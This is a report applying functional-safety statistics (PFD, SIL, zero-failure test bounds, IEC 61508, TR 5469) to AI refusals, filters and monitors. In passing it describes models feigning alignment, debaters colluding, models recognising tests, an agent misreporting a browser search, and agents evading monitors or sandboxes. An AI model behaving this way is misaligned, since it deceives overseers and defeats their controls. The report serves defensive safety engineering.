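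Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, with seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Three of the techniques train a model on feedback about its answers. One uses feedback from people, another from a second AI system, and the third from a supervisor weaker than the model. Dung and Mai conclude that these three techniques share almost all their failure conditions. For example, all three could fail if a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer is nearly as hard as producing it.

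Two other techniques complement each other better. In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. This might expose a deceptive model, but it could fail if the two systems collude. *Representation engineering* finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It isn't vulnerable to collusion, but a model that was already deceptive might evade it. Both techniques could still fail if the model behaves well in training but differently in new situations.

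Dung and Mai call their theoretical analysis exploratory. They did not measure how often any technique fails, so nobody can derive a β from their table. They also left out monitoring, one of the main safeguards in use. But a developer can apply the same method to its own safeguards without failure data, as an analyst can with a LOPA worksheet.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured shared errors directly by testing 38 models on ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, correcting for chance and for how tempting each question's wrong answers were. On their scale, 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. They also estimated how differently the models produce text, based on how well a compression program could use patterns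 in one model's answers to shorten another's. Pairs that produced text most similarly averaged 0.167 on the shared-error scale, and the most different pairs averaged 0.086. Choosing dissimilar models could therefore roughly halve the shared errors above chance, but would not eliminate them. Differences in the meaning of the models' answers did not help predict shared errors, since the average was nearly the same for the pairs closest in meaning and those furthest apart.

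*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports stronger correlations in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of models from three companies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Neither study measured missed requests for dangerous help, but both give reason to doubt that a filter is independent simply because its base model comes from another company.

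### Measuring the overlap

The hypothetical target in an earlier section allowed an AI model's safeguards to fail in one attempt in 200, a PFD of 0.005. Refusals with a PFD of 0.1 and a filter with a PFD of 0.05 would meet it exactly if their failures were independent, since 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. If the filter instead misses 40% of the requests that get past the refusals, the combined PFD is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, eight times the limit. The developer can estimate the 40% by testing the filter on requests that got past the refusals. Testing it on a general sample of harmful requests would give the lower figure of 5%.

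The developer also has to test the safeguards in the arrangement it will use. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compares seven defences against jailbreaks, including how often they refuse harmless prompts. The strictest defence alone refused 39% of these prompts. If the seven had made independent mistakes, at least one would have refused 81%. Because they tended to refuse the same prompts, combining their separate results gave only 60%, so the overlap helps honest users. But when the researchers ran all seven as one system, it refused 83% because the defences affected one another, an effect that could not have been predicted from tests of each defence alone.

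Measuring how much safeguards' failures overlap becomes harder as the safeguards improve, because joint failures become too rare to count. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify an assumption of independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a team whose earlier programs had little overlap in their failures can't be nearly certain of the same result next time.

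### What could earn separate credit

Since developers can rarely prove that two safeguards are independent, the best reason to give the second one credit is that it uses a different mechanism and so may have trouble with different demands. In the numerical example, suppose the second safeguard also finds 10% of demands hard, but not the same ones as the first. Both would then miss only about 0.0019 of all demands, about a fifth of the rate if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues cite a related argument by Littlewood and Miller that teams using different development methods may together produce more dependable systems.

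Identity verification is an example. A cleverly worded request may deceive both the model and a filter, but it doesn't affect whether a bank or passport office can confirm who the user is. The check can therefore earn credit that a second filter would not. It still isn't fully independent, because a well-funded group may be good at both obtaining false identities and writing jailbreaks. Both safeguards are weak against such a group, just as both are weak against hard demands in the example. The developer should estimate how often the identity check stops people who can get past the filters, and use that figure in the calculation.

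Fixed rules are another kind of check that does not depend on an AI model's judgement. For instance, a rule can stop an agent from sending a payment to an account that is not in the company's records. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that AI monitors reading the same source of evidence tended to fail together, and that using separate sources and a rule-based check helped. However, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a test in which a layer of fixed rules missed 52.9% of the cases it should have caught. Even if its failures were completely independent, such a layer would only about halve the risk.

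A safeguard deserves less credit for independence if the only difference is that another organisation supplies it. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes at universities 3,000 miles apart. An outside supplier's filter may have been trained on much of the same public text as the developer's model, and if it uses the developer's definition of a dangerous request, it will also repeat any omission in that definition. An outside organisation is more useful for preventing shared management failures, such as a decision to weaken every safeguard before a product launch, but it needs the authority to refuse when the developer wants to relax its safeguard.

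Process engineers also keep protection separate from the system it protects, for example by giving a tank's trip its own sensor, controller and valve. The equivalent for an AI agent is a monitor that the agent can't alter, switch off or supply with false records. The monitor should run under separate access rights and get its evidence directly from the computers involved, not from the agent's account of what it did. If the agent helps to write the monitor's code, people or other tools have to check that code, because a flaw in the agent could otherwise be reproduced in the monitor.

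Under the same rule, a developer should not give much credit to a monitor that is another copy of the agent's model, even though the copy may be the most capable monitor available. Suppose the agent attempts a forbidden action in one task in ten. The copy misses 5% of forbidden actions in a general test, but 60% of those the agent actually attempts, because it shares the agent's blind spots. A simpler monitor from an unrelated source misses 20% in either case. The copy misses a quarter as many forbidden actions as the simpler monitor in the general test, but it would let one through in 6% of the agent's tasks, compared with 2% for the simpler monitor.

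## What testing can show when few or no failures have been seen

A developer that wants to show that its safeguards have a low probability of failure on demand (PFD) will usually rely on tests. But good safeguards rarely fail, so the tests may produce no failures. Statisticians then work out how high the PFD could be before a run with no failures would be surprising. They don't just divide failures by tests, because zero failures in 600 tests would give a PFD of zero, which isn't credible.

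### The zero-failure bound

If each harmful request again has an independent probability *p* of getting past the safeguards, the probability that they stop all of *n* requests is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The developer finds the bound at 95% confidence by setting this expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p*. The answer is close to 3 ÷ *n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 99% confidence, the expression equals 0.01 and the bound is about 4.6 ÷ *n*. Here, 95% confidence means that a safeguard with a PFD at or above the bound would have at most a 5% chance of passing every test.

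Showing that a system meets the hypothetical target from earlier sections, a PFD of 0.005, therefore takes about 600 tests without a failure at 95% confidence, or 920 at 99%. The stricter target of 0.00005 per request, which assumes each person makes 100 tries, takes about 60,000 tests without a failure at 95% confidence, or 92,000 at 99%.

A safeguard can meet its target and still fail a test that allows no failures in 600 requests. With a PFD of 0.001, a fifth of the 0.005 target, it has a 45% chance of failing at least once. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a PFD of about 0.00009, about a sixtieth of the target.

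Annex D of IEC 61508 Part 7 applies the same formula to existing software with a record of use. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its figures.

| SIL | PFD | Clean demands, 95% confidence | Clean demands, 99% confidence | Clean hours in continuous use, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | 300 | 460 | 3 million |
| 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 30 million |
| 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 300 million |
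| 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | 300,000 | 460,000 | 3 billion |

These figures correspond to the strict end of each band. In a similar table in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) show that 30 clean demands are enough for a PFD below 0.1, the upper limit of SIL 1. The 300 demands in Annex D support a PFD below 0.01. This is why a target of 0.005 needs only 600 clean tests, although it lies in the SIL 2 band.

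### What one failure changes

If one of the 600 requests gets through, the developer can no longer claim a PFD below 0.005, because the bound at 95% confidence rises from about 3 ÷ *n* to about 4.7 ÷ *n*.

| Failures | Bound on the PFD after 600 tests | Tests needed to support 0.005 | Tests needed to support 0.00005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 600 | 60,000 |
| 1 | 0.0079 | 950 | 95,000 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 1,260 | 126,000 |
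| 5 | 0.017 | 2,100 | 210,000 |

The developer has to choose a row of the table before testing starts. Suppose it plans 600 tests, gets one failure, and then runs another 350 because the table allows one failure in 950. A safeguard with a PFD of exactly 0.005 would pass under one row or the other about 7.5% of the time, so the developer could no longer claim 95% confidence.

In practice, the developer will probably repair the flaw that let the request through. According to Daniels and Tudor, any failure means starting the count again. The table shows that a failure alone does not require this, but a repair does, because the earlier tests were done on the unrepaired safeguard. Daniels and Tudor compare two programs that have each run for 10,000 hours. One has never failed, while the other has failed ten times and its developers have fixed all ten faults. Neither program has a known fault,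 but only the second is likely to fail again.

Repairs also bring less and less improvement, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. They also cite a study of some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

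### Even odds of lasting as long again

The zero-failure bound limits the PFD but does not directly give the chance that the safeguards will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this in 1993 with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge, the chance that a system with *n* clean demands behind it gets through another *m* is:

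*n* ÷ (*n* + *m*)

When *m* equals *n*, the probability is one half, so a system that has run without failure for some period has only an even chance of lasting as long again. If it failed once in the first period, the fraction is squared and the probability falls to one in four.

After 600 clean tests, the AI safeguards would have about an 11% chance of stopping all of the next 5,000 requests, which is a year's worth if 50 people each try 100 times. For a 95% chance of a year without a failure, the developer would need about 95,000 clean tests. These figures are consistent with the earlier bound. The same starting belief gives a 95% probability that the PFD is below 3 ÷ *n*, which is 0.005 after 600 tests, but even a PFD well below 0.005 allows several failures in 5,000 requests.

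An observer who already has good reason to trust the system can claim more. But Littlewood and Strigini found that for very high reliability, nearly all the confidence must come from this earlier belief. An observer who concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that a system has even odds of running for a million hours must have believed much the same before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for evidence that could justify such a belief. A developer might point to its record. If its methods have met the target on all eight earlier projects, and nothing else is known, the probability that they meet it on the ninth is (8 + 1) ÷ (8 + 2), or 90%. This is too low to support a claim of extreme reliability, and it assumes that the new project resembles the old ones. A mathematical proof can contain errors, and it applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may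 be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they concluded that it could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Nobody could know that a complex program had reached such reliability until it had been in use for a very long time.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion for aircraft systems. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years on average before it failed in testing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average. They found an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs and that engineers can test much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month in service and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could simulate the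 million years in 16 days. They thought few real systems would qualify, because systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and somebody also has to check each answer.

In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini maintain their conclusion but reject a common reading of it. Other engineers had cited them as saying that no test can support a PFD below 0.0001 or 0.00001. They had set no such limit, because what testing can support depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford. Cheaper computing had already made much longer tests possible. Doubt then shifted to other questions, such as whether the test equipment reproduces real conditions and whether the method for judging each result is correct.

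The protection system for a proposed British reactor design needed a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of one in a billion, compared with one in ten million for Sizewell B 20 years earlier. By the zero-failure bound, demonstrating the newer figure would take three billion demands without a failure.

### The dispute over software

The calculation treats trials of the software as a Bernoulli process, like repeated tosses of a coin. Each trial has two possible outcomes, the probability of failure never changes, and no trial affects another. Ladkin and Littlewood argue, as Short does, that software can fit this description because the inputs that trigger its faults arrive unpredictably.

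They set strict conditions:

- The inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the record.
- Somebody must have detected every failure.
- The program must start each trial in the same state, or behave as if it did.
- The probability of failure must stay constant.
- No unnoticed feature of the surroundings may affect the result.

"The same distribution" here means an identical one. For instance, some programs enter a maintenance mode when they receive a particular combination of inputs. If that combination never occurred in the record but occasionally occurs in a new plant, the program will fail there, even though the inputs are otherwise the same. As an example of the last condition, a developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

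Daniels and Tudor think that most software cannot meet these conditions, mainly because it has memory. They describe a program that counts its runs and cannot store a number above 65,535. It works perfectly 65,535 times, so an engineer who had watched every run would be very confident in it, but it fails on the next run. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each provides the same evidence as running one copy for a million hours, because a fault that takes two hours to develop would never appear in the first test.

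Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replies that these examples break the method's conditions, so the fault is in the modelling rather than the method. Runs of the counting program are not independent, because each one changes the counter. In the 29 February example, the date is an input, and no test on past dates can represent future ones. Ladkin's own example is a device that shuts down a nuclear reactor. It starts from the same state every time, responds to one kind of signal and then resets itself completely. He also warns that refusing to use operating records has a drawback. A colleague's company makes sensors whose software has not failed for decades. Because the software is older than IEC 61508, the company would nominally have to replace it with new, unproven code before using the sensors in a new safety-critical system.

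The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Daniels and Tudor make an exception for simple interlocks, and Ladkin accepts that nobody can simply look up a figure in Annex D. Ladkin and Littlewood know of very few cases in which a company has adequately demonstrated its software's reliability to an assessor. They even reject the evidence of a hypothetical client whose operating system has run for 100 million hours without failure, because the exact sequence of inputs between starting and stopping such a system hardly ever recurs. The two sides still disagree mainly about how often real software meets the conditions. Evidence from both suggests that large programs with memory rarely do.

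### The same conditions for an AI safeguard

A filter that judges each message on its own is closer to the reactor device than to the operating system. It may contain billions of numbers, but it keeps no memory between messages, so earlier tests cannot affect later ones. If the safeguard also uses earlier messages or an account's history, each trial has to be a whole conversation, or everything one person does. For an AI agent that works for hours, each trial has to be the whole task.

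Tests may also not be independent if the requests resemble one another. Suppose a developer writes 20 harmful requests and has a model reword each one 30 times. If the safeguards always treat all the versions of a request alike, the 600 tests provide only as much information as 20. A run with no failures then supports a PFD of 0.14 instead of 0.005.

Representative demands are much harder to obtain. A red team writes requests that it expects to succeed, so the share that gets through is not an estimate of the PFD in ordinary use. A test with no failures may still understate the PFD, since real attackers may know methods the red team did not try. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI give some evidence that deliberately difficult requests predict behaviour in use poorly. OpenAI keeps a set of prompts that led earlier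 models to misbehave. They tested whether results on this set correctly predicted whether a type of disallowed content would become more or less common with the next model. Among the 13 cases where the rate in real use changed by at least half, the predicted direction was right in seven, about as good as chance.

The model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It classified about 99 to 100% of records from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5% of real conversations. This shows that a model can tell the two apart when asked, but not that it usually does so or changes its behaviour as a result. Still, a developer can't assume that a model refuses as reliably in real use as it does in an obvious test.

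A test result also holds only while the safeguards stay the same, and developers often update models, their standing instructions and filters. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more over one model's lifetime than between successive models, although changes to instructions may explain part of this. A developer can rerun 600 automated tests after every update, but it needs new requests each time, because if it has trained the filter on the old ones, a run without failures shows only that the filter has learned them.

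Finally, testing counts only the failures that are detected. Developers commonly use another AI model as a grader to decide whether a response is harmful. If the grader detects only half of the harmful responses, 600 apparently clean tests support a PFD of 0.01 instead of 0.005. If it never detects one kind of harmful response, no number of tests will reveal that kind. A grader that also wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 would produce about 60 false alarms in 60,000 tests, and people would have to check each of them. The developer has less evidence of failures in real use, because someone who gets help with a weapon has no reason to report it and may do the rest of the work elsewhere.

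Doubt about these conditions can matter more than the number of tests. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) gives the example of new airliner models, 90% of which have at most one accident per ten million flights, while the other 10% have one per hundred. A passenger who doesn't know which kind a new model is faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the bad models. Similarly, suppose a developer has 600 clean tests but sees a 10% chance that they don't represent real requests, in which case the PFD could be 0.2. The developer's overall estimate should be about 0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0245, almost five times the target. With 60,000 clean tests from the same source, it would still be about 0.02. Strigini adds that safe operation gradually reduces such doubt if people monitor the system strictly. For an AI model, that again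 depends on noticing failures.

### What cheap tests make possible

A depot that tests its trip once a year would need 600 years to collect 600 results. An AI developer can send a filter 600 requests in minutes, however rarely such requests arrive in use, so its filters come close to Butler and Finelli's exception. If the developer defines a fixed population of requests and samples it at random, supporting a SIL 1 or SIL 2 figure takes between 30 and 4,600 tests without a failure, depending on the confidence required and whether the developer follows Annex D. The 300,000 tests needed for SIL 4 are also feasible, since Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations. The figure applies only to the chosen population, but for that population it is as well founded as the PFD of many valves, which depends on failure records from other plants.

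Popular models also receive a very large number of real requests, which are the best source of representative test requests. Sampling them works well for finding common kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues calculated that any new type of misbehaviour occurring in more than about 0.003% of responses would very probably have appeared at least ten times in their sample of about 700,000. They assumed that their audit would catch anything that frequent.

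Serious attempts to get help with a weapon are much rarer. If one conversation in 100,000 contained such an attempt, the developer would have to search 60 million conversations to find 600 attempts. It would also have to find the attempts that its filters had missed.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

Since 2025, researchers have developed ways to estimate failure rates that are too low for ordinary testing to measure. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Even when the model refuses, researchers can measure or estimate its probability of answering, which shows how close it came to answering in a way that the refusal alone does not.

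Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that checking only one answer per request can miss many harmful responses. They sent 313 harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, to five openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when they drew 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

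Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to make it refuse less often and drew answers from this unsafe version. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it, compared with the unsafe version. An answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. With about 500 answers, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Five hundred harmless answers from the original model would only have supported an upper bound of 60 in 10,000.

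The method requires access to the model's internals, and its estimate can be too low if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of harm that the original produces. It also gives the probability for only one exact wording. Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking wording changes could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a developer needs estimates for many requests. Methods for finding rare behaviours efficiently are still at an early stage. In tests for *PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for this task, no earlier training method beat the simple baseline of collecting real examples of the behaviour and training the model to produce more like them.

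In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, aimed to forecast rare harmful answers across many requests. They measured the probability that each test request would produce a given harmful answer, and looked at how the highest probability grew with the number of requests. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and similar rare events, suggests that this growth follows a regular curve under fairly general conditions. They fitted the curve to the ten riskiest requests and extended it to larger numbers of requests.

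Suppose the riskiest 1% of requests each have at least a 0.0001 chance of producing the harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 0.001 chance. Between these two groups, the natural logarithm of the minimum probability rises from −9.2 to −6.9, a quarter of the way to zero. If it covers a quarter of the remaining distance with each further tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 requests should have a chance of about 0.006, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 0.02. A developer could therefore expect harmful answers in use even if every test had ended in a refusal.

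Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the model was to give a particular output in response to the worst request among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. Some forecasts were much worse, which raised the average error across all settings to the equivalent of a factor of about 50. Most of this work measured the probability of one specific sentence. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key piece of information, the average error was a factor of about 1.5.

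Such forecasts support stronger claims than the zero-failure bound because they add an assumption about the shape of the curve. This assumption plays the same role as the prior belief in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis, but researchers can at least check it against larger samples. Jones and colleagues checked it only up to hundreds of thousands of requests, while popular models receive billions. They also took their test requests and the later ones from the same source. They did not study attackers who change their requests in response to the model, and whose requests therefore no longer come from the distribution behind the curve.

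The third approach makes the test requests as realistic as possible. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, such as inventing facts or producing hateful content, to forecast how often each would occur in real use. Across three releases, the forecasts correlated strongly with the rates later found (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most were within a factor of two to five. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, in the forecast of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

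The forecasts were most useful when rates changed. They correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where OpenAI's set of difficult prompts did little better than chance. But for GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, one of the preregistered comparisons. OpenAI now uses the method in its pre-release safety review, alongside red-teaming and targeted tests.

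Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. OpenAI also points out that companies usually can't share private conversations with outside evaluators. When Williams and colleagues instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. An independent evaluator could therefore use public conversations to roughly check a company's figures for common misbehaviour, but they are unlikely to contain enough serious attempts at weapons misuse to test a PFD of 0.005.

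## Setting a control target for AI without failure rates

A developer can run tens of thousands of tests on a filter, but it cannot collect enough serious attempts at weapons misuse to learn how often the filter fails against them. The filter's key control indicator (KCI) must therefore rest partly on something other than an observed failure rate. Alternatives include rules about where AI may be used, a share of the failure budget reserved for statistical error, expert estimates, and targets that don't use probabilities.

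### AI classes and usage levels

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 marks AI as "not recommended" for SIL 2 and above. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) gives the reasons, including that AI may make software harder to understand, predict, test and check against its specification. The paper identifies only one safety standard that allowed AI, the car industry's ISO 26262, and that was because the standard doesn't mention AI.

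Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the entry on AI in IEC 61508 concerns AI that forecasts or corrects faults in a control system. The entry does not directly address a trained model that performs the safety function itself.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, the 2024 technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards reprints, has a more detailed scheme, in which engineers first determine what the AI does. The right-hand column below gives examples for language models that do not come from the report.

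| Usage level | Role of the AI | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make decisions automatically | A filter that blocks requests |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A monitor that alerts staff, who decide what to do |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A model that writes the code for a rule-based check |
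| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that makes no automatic decisions | A model that writes the code for a dashboard |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A model that spots suspicious new accounts, so that fewer harmful requests arrive |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An assistant on a computer isolated from the safety system |

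They then assign the technology to a class:

- *Class I*: engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards.
- *Class II*: existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify extra requirements and methods that achieve the necessary risk reduction.
- *Class III*: existing standards are not enough, and nobody can identify extra methods that would be.

Parts of one component may belong to different classes. Engineers can review the software libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic as they would any other code, so these can be Class I, while the trained network is more likely to be Class II or III.

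No suitable set of methods was known in 2024 for Class III technology at levels A1 to C, so a company has no basis for claiming a SIL for it. At level D, a company may use any class of technology because other safeguards provide all the risk reduction.

### Where a language model would fall

A filter that blocks requests is at level A1, and so are a model's own refusals if the developer counts them towards its target. Neither fits Class I, because existing methods check software against a specification, and nobody has written a complete specification of which text gives usable help with a weapon.

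Whether a safeguard is Class II or III depends on how much the developer needs it to reduce risk, because the extra methods for Class II have to achieve "the necessary risk reduction". A small filter that classifies one message at a time might qualify as Class II if it needs a PFD of only 0.1 against a defined range of requests. The developer could list the properties the filter should have, such as giving the same result when someone rewords a request, and test for each.

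A general-purpose model that has to refuse determined attackers with a PFD of 0.0005 fits Class III much better. Rewording a prompt in harmless-looking ways can change the model's chance of giving a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, and no accepted method shows that every such rewording has been found. On this reading, a developer could not claim SIL 3 for a large language model as its main safeguard against weapons misuse. Calling the refusals an extra precaution would put them at level C, but Class III has no accepted methods there either. The classification could change, because it depends on which methods engineers know at the time.

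The scheme also requires AI at levels A1 to C to finish learning before it enters service. A developer may still retrain a filter offline, but each new version needs its own evidence, which conflicts with the need to block newly published jailbreaks within a day or so.

### Keeping the AI out of the safety function

Level D avoids these problems, and *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) shows how engineers can use it. An AI system predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, to help operators understand the situation. A separate emergency shutdown runs on a conventional safety controller. A fault in the AI, or in the software that monitors it, may cause an unnecessary response but cannot stop the shutdown from working. The SIL applies to the shutdown, so nobody has to estimate the AI's failure rate.

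The arrangement works because a conventional device can detect hydrogen. No simple device can recognise a request for help with a weapon, so a developer that removed AI from its safeguards would have little left to detect such requests. Railways have a similar difficulty detecting obstacles on the track. According to *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), railways do not currently use AI for this, because lives depend on the result and the function needs a high SIL.

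Level D is more practical for AI agents, whose harmful actions often have to pass through ordinary equipment. TR 5469 gives a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, as an example of adequate separation. A developer could run an agent in a sandbox and set a SIL for the mechanism that blocks outside connections. That mechanism would need to withstand any attempts by the agent to get around it, which a hardware failure rate does not cover.

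### AI in the third edition of IEC 61508

The third edition will build on the same classes. The IEC's draft of Part 1, which went to a vote in 2025, covers Class I software, and also Class II software when combined with ISO/IEC TS 22440. A Class III model would not have a SIL, even if it ran on a SIL 2 computer.

The IEC has not yet published the edition, so the final wording may differ from the draft. According to the list of changes in Genorma's catalogue, the edition limits its requirements on AI, human factors and security to the hazard and risk analysis and refers to outside guidance for the rest. TS 22440 will therefore contain most of what a developer of a Class II filter would have to do.

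A joint working group of experts on AI and functional safety is writing TS 22440, according to BSI's notice of the project. The first part contains the requirements, and DIN, the German standards body, lists it as a project begun in February 2025. The third part contains examples, including details on machine learning, and was a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

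The draft of Part 1 acknowledges that engineers generally cannot quantify the probability of systematic failures, but it allows a company to treat the target for a safety function as achieved if the company has met all the requirements. A developer of a Class II filter could therefore claim SIL 2 without measuring a SIL 2 failure rate. This approach is attractive because an assessor can check whether the developer did the required work. But Bishop found that conventional software developed under a process that complies with SIL 1 can fail far more often than SIL 1 allows, and engineers have far less experience with trained models.

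In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) also doubts the picture of AI behind TR 5469, which he describes as a conventional algorithm consulting a trained model that contains knowledge, for example to make a prediction. He compares it with a NASA experiment in which a neural network helped to fly an F-15 fighter. The network's output changed the commands to the aircraft's controls, which changed the flight, which changed the network's next input. Ladkin concludes that the considerations in TR 5469 do not automatically apply to such systems.

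His paper excludes large language models, but the comparison is useful for them too. A filter that reads a message and returns a score resembles a model that an algorithm queries. An agent that edits files, runs programs and responds to the results is closer to the F-15, because its actions determine what it has to deal with next.

### Giving statistical error a share of the budget

Braband, of the railway equipment maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, start from the fact that engineers determine a SIL without considering what is inside the safety system. The hazard is the same whether the device contains relays, ordinary software or a neural network, so an AI safeguard can have a required SIL like any other. Only the method of showing that it meets the SIL has to change.

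They observe that machine learning resembles fitting a curve to data, and that a fitted curve makes errors at a rate people can estimate. They propose to count these errors with the random hardware failures. In their SIL 1 example, the PFD must not exceed 0.1. They give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the AI algorithm, then divide the algorithm's share again:

0.05 = α + 2γ

Here α is the probability of a dangerous misclassification, calculated with pessimistic values for the average and spread of the data. The developer has estimated both from a limited sample, and γ is the probability that the true average or spread is worse than its pessimistic value. Braband and Schäbe set α at 0.025 and γ at 0.0125.

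Suppose a sensor's readings in a dangerous state follow a normal curve with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1, and the device treats any reading above a certain limit as safe. If the developer knew the mean and standard deviation exactly, a limit of 11.96 would give an α of 0.025. If the developer estimated them from 100 readings, the limit would need to be about 12.6, and with 1,000 readings about 12.1. Having less data therefore requires a stricter limit, which causes more false alarms.

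The same accounting makes the AI target from earlier sections harder to meet. A run of 600 clean tests supports a PFD of 0.005 at 95% confidence, but the remaining 5% chance that the bound is wrong is ten times the target. To keep the sum of the bound and that chance within 0.005, the developer needs about 1,700 clean tests. For a target of 0.00005, the number rises from 60,000 to about 270,000. This method is cautious, because it treats the safeguard as certain to fail whenever the bound is wrong, but it prevents a developer from making a strong claim at a low level of confidence.

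Hardware faults should take up little of the failure budget for a language model's filter. If the developer refuses all requests whenever the filter is down, a broken server causes inconvenience but no danger.

The weak point is the assumption that the data follow a normal curve. In the sensor example, a SIL 4 budget of 0.0001 divided in the same proportions would give an α of 0.000025. The limit would then be more than four standard deviations above the average, where a sample of 100 readings would almost certainly contain nothing. The claim would depend on the assumption holding in a range nobody had observed. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because they assumed that they knew the true model. They set other researchers a problem that sounds almost as simple: given points on a plane, already sorted into two groups, under what checkable assumptions could anyone make a safety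 argument for a program that classifies new points? They think that without an answer, at least some types of AI algorithm cannot be used for safety.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) objects to the whole approach. AI failures are systematic, like those of other software. Khlaaf argues that measuring them as if they were random is technically infeasible and does not help developers find the design problems that cause them.

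Short and Ladkin answer the charge of infeasibility, since a fixed program can have a failure rate for a given stream of inputs. But the rest of Khlaaf's objection holds. A developer that knows its filter misses one request in 200 does not know which ones or why, and an attacker may find out first.

### Grading the rigour by the difficulty of the task

*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert et al., 2023) keeps the levels without calculating a failure rate. It starts with the ordinary SIL and adjusts it for the complexity of the AI's task, which depends on how varied the inputs are and how much room for choice there is in the correct output. The resulting AI-SIL determines which development and testing methods the developers should use.

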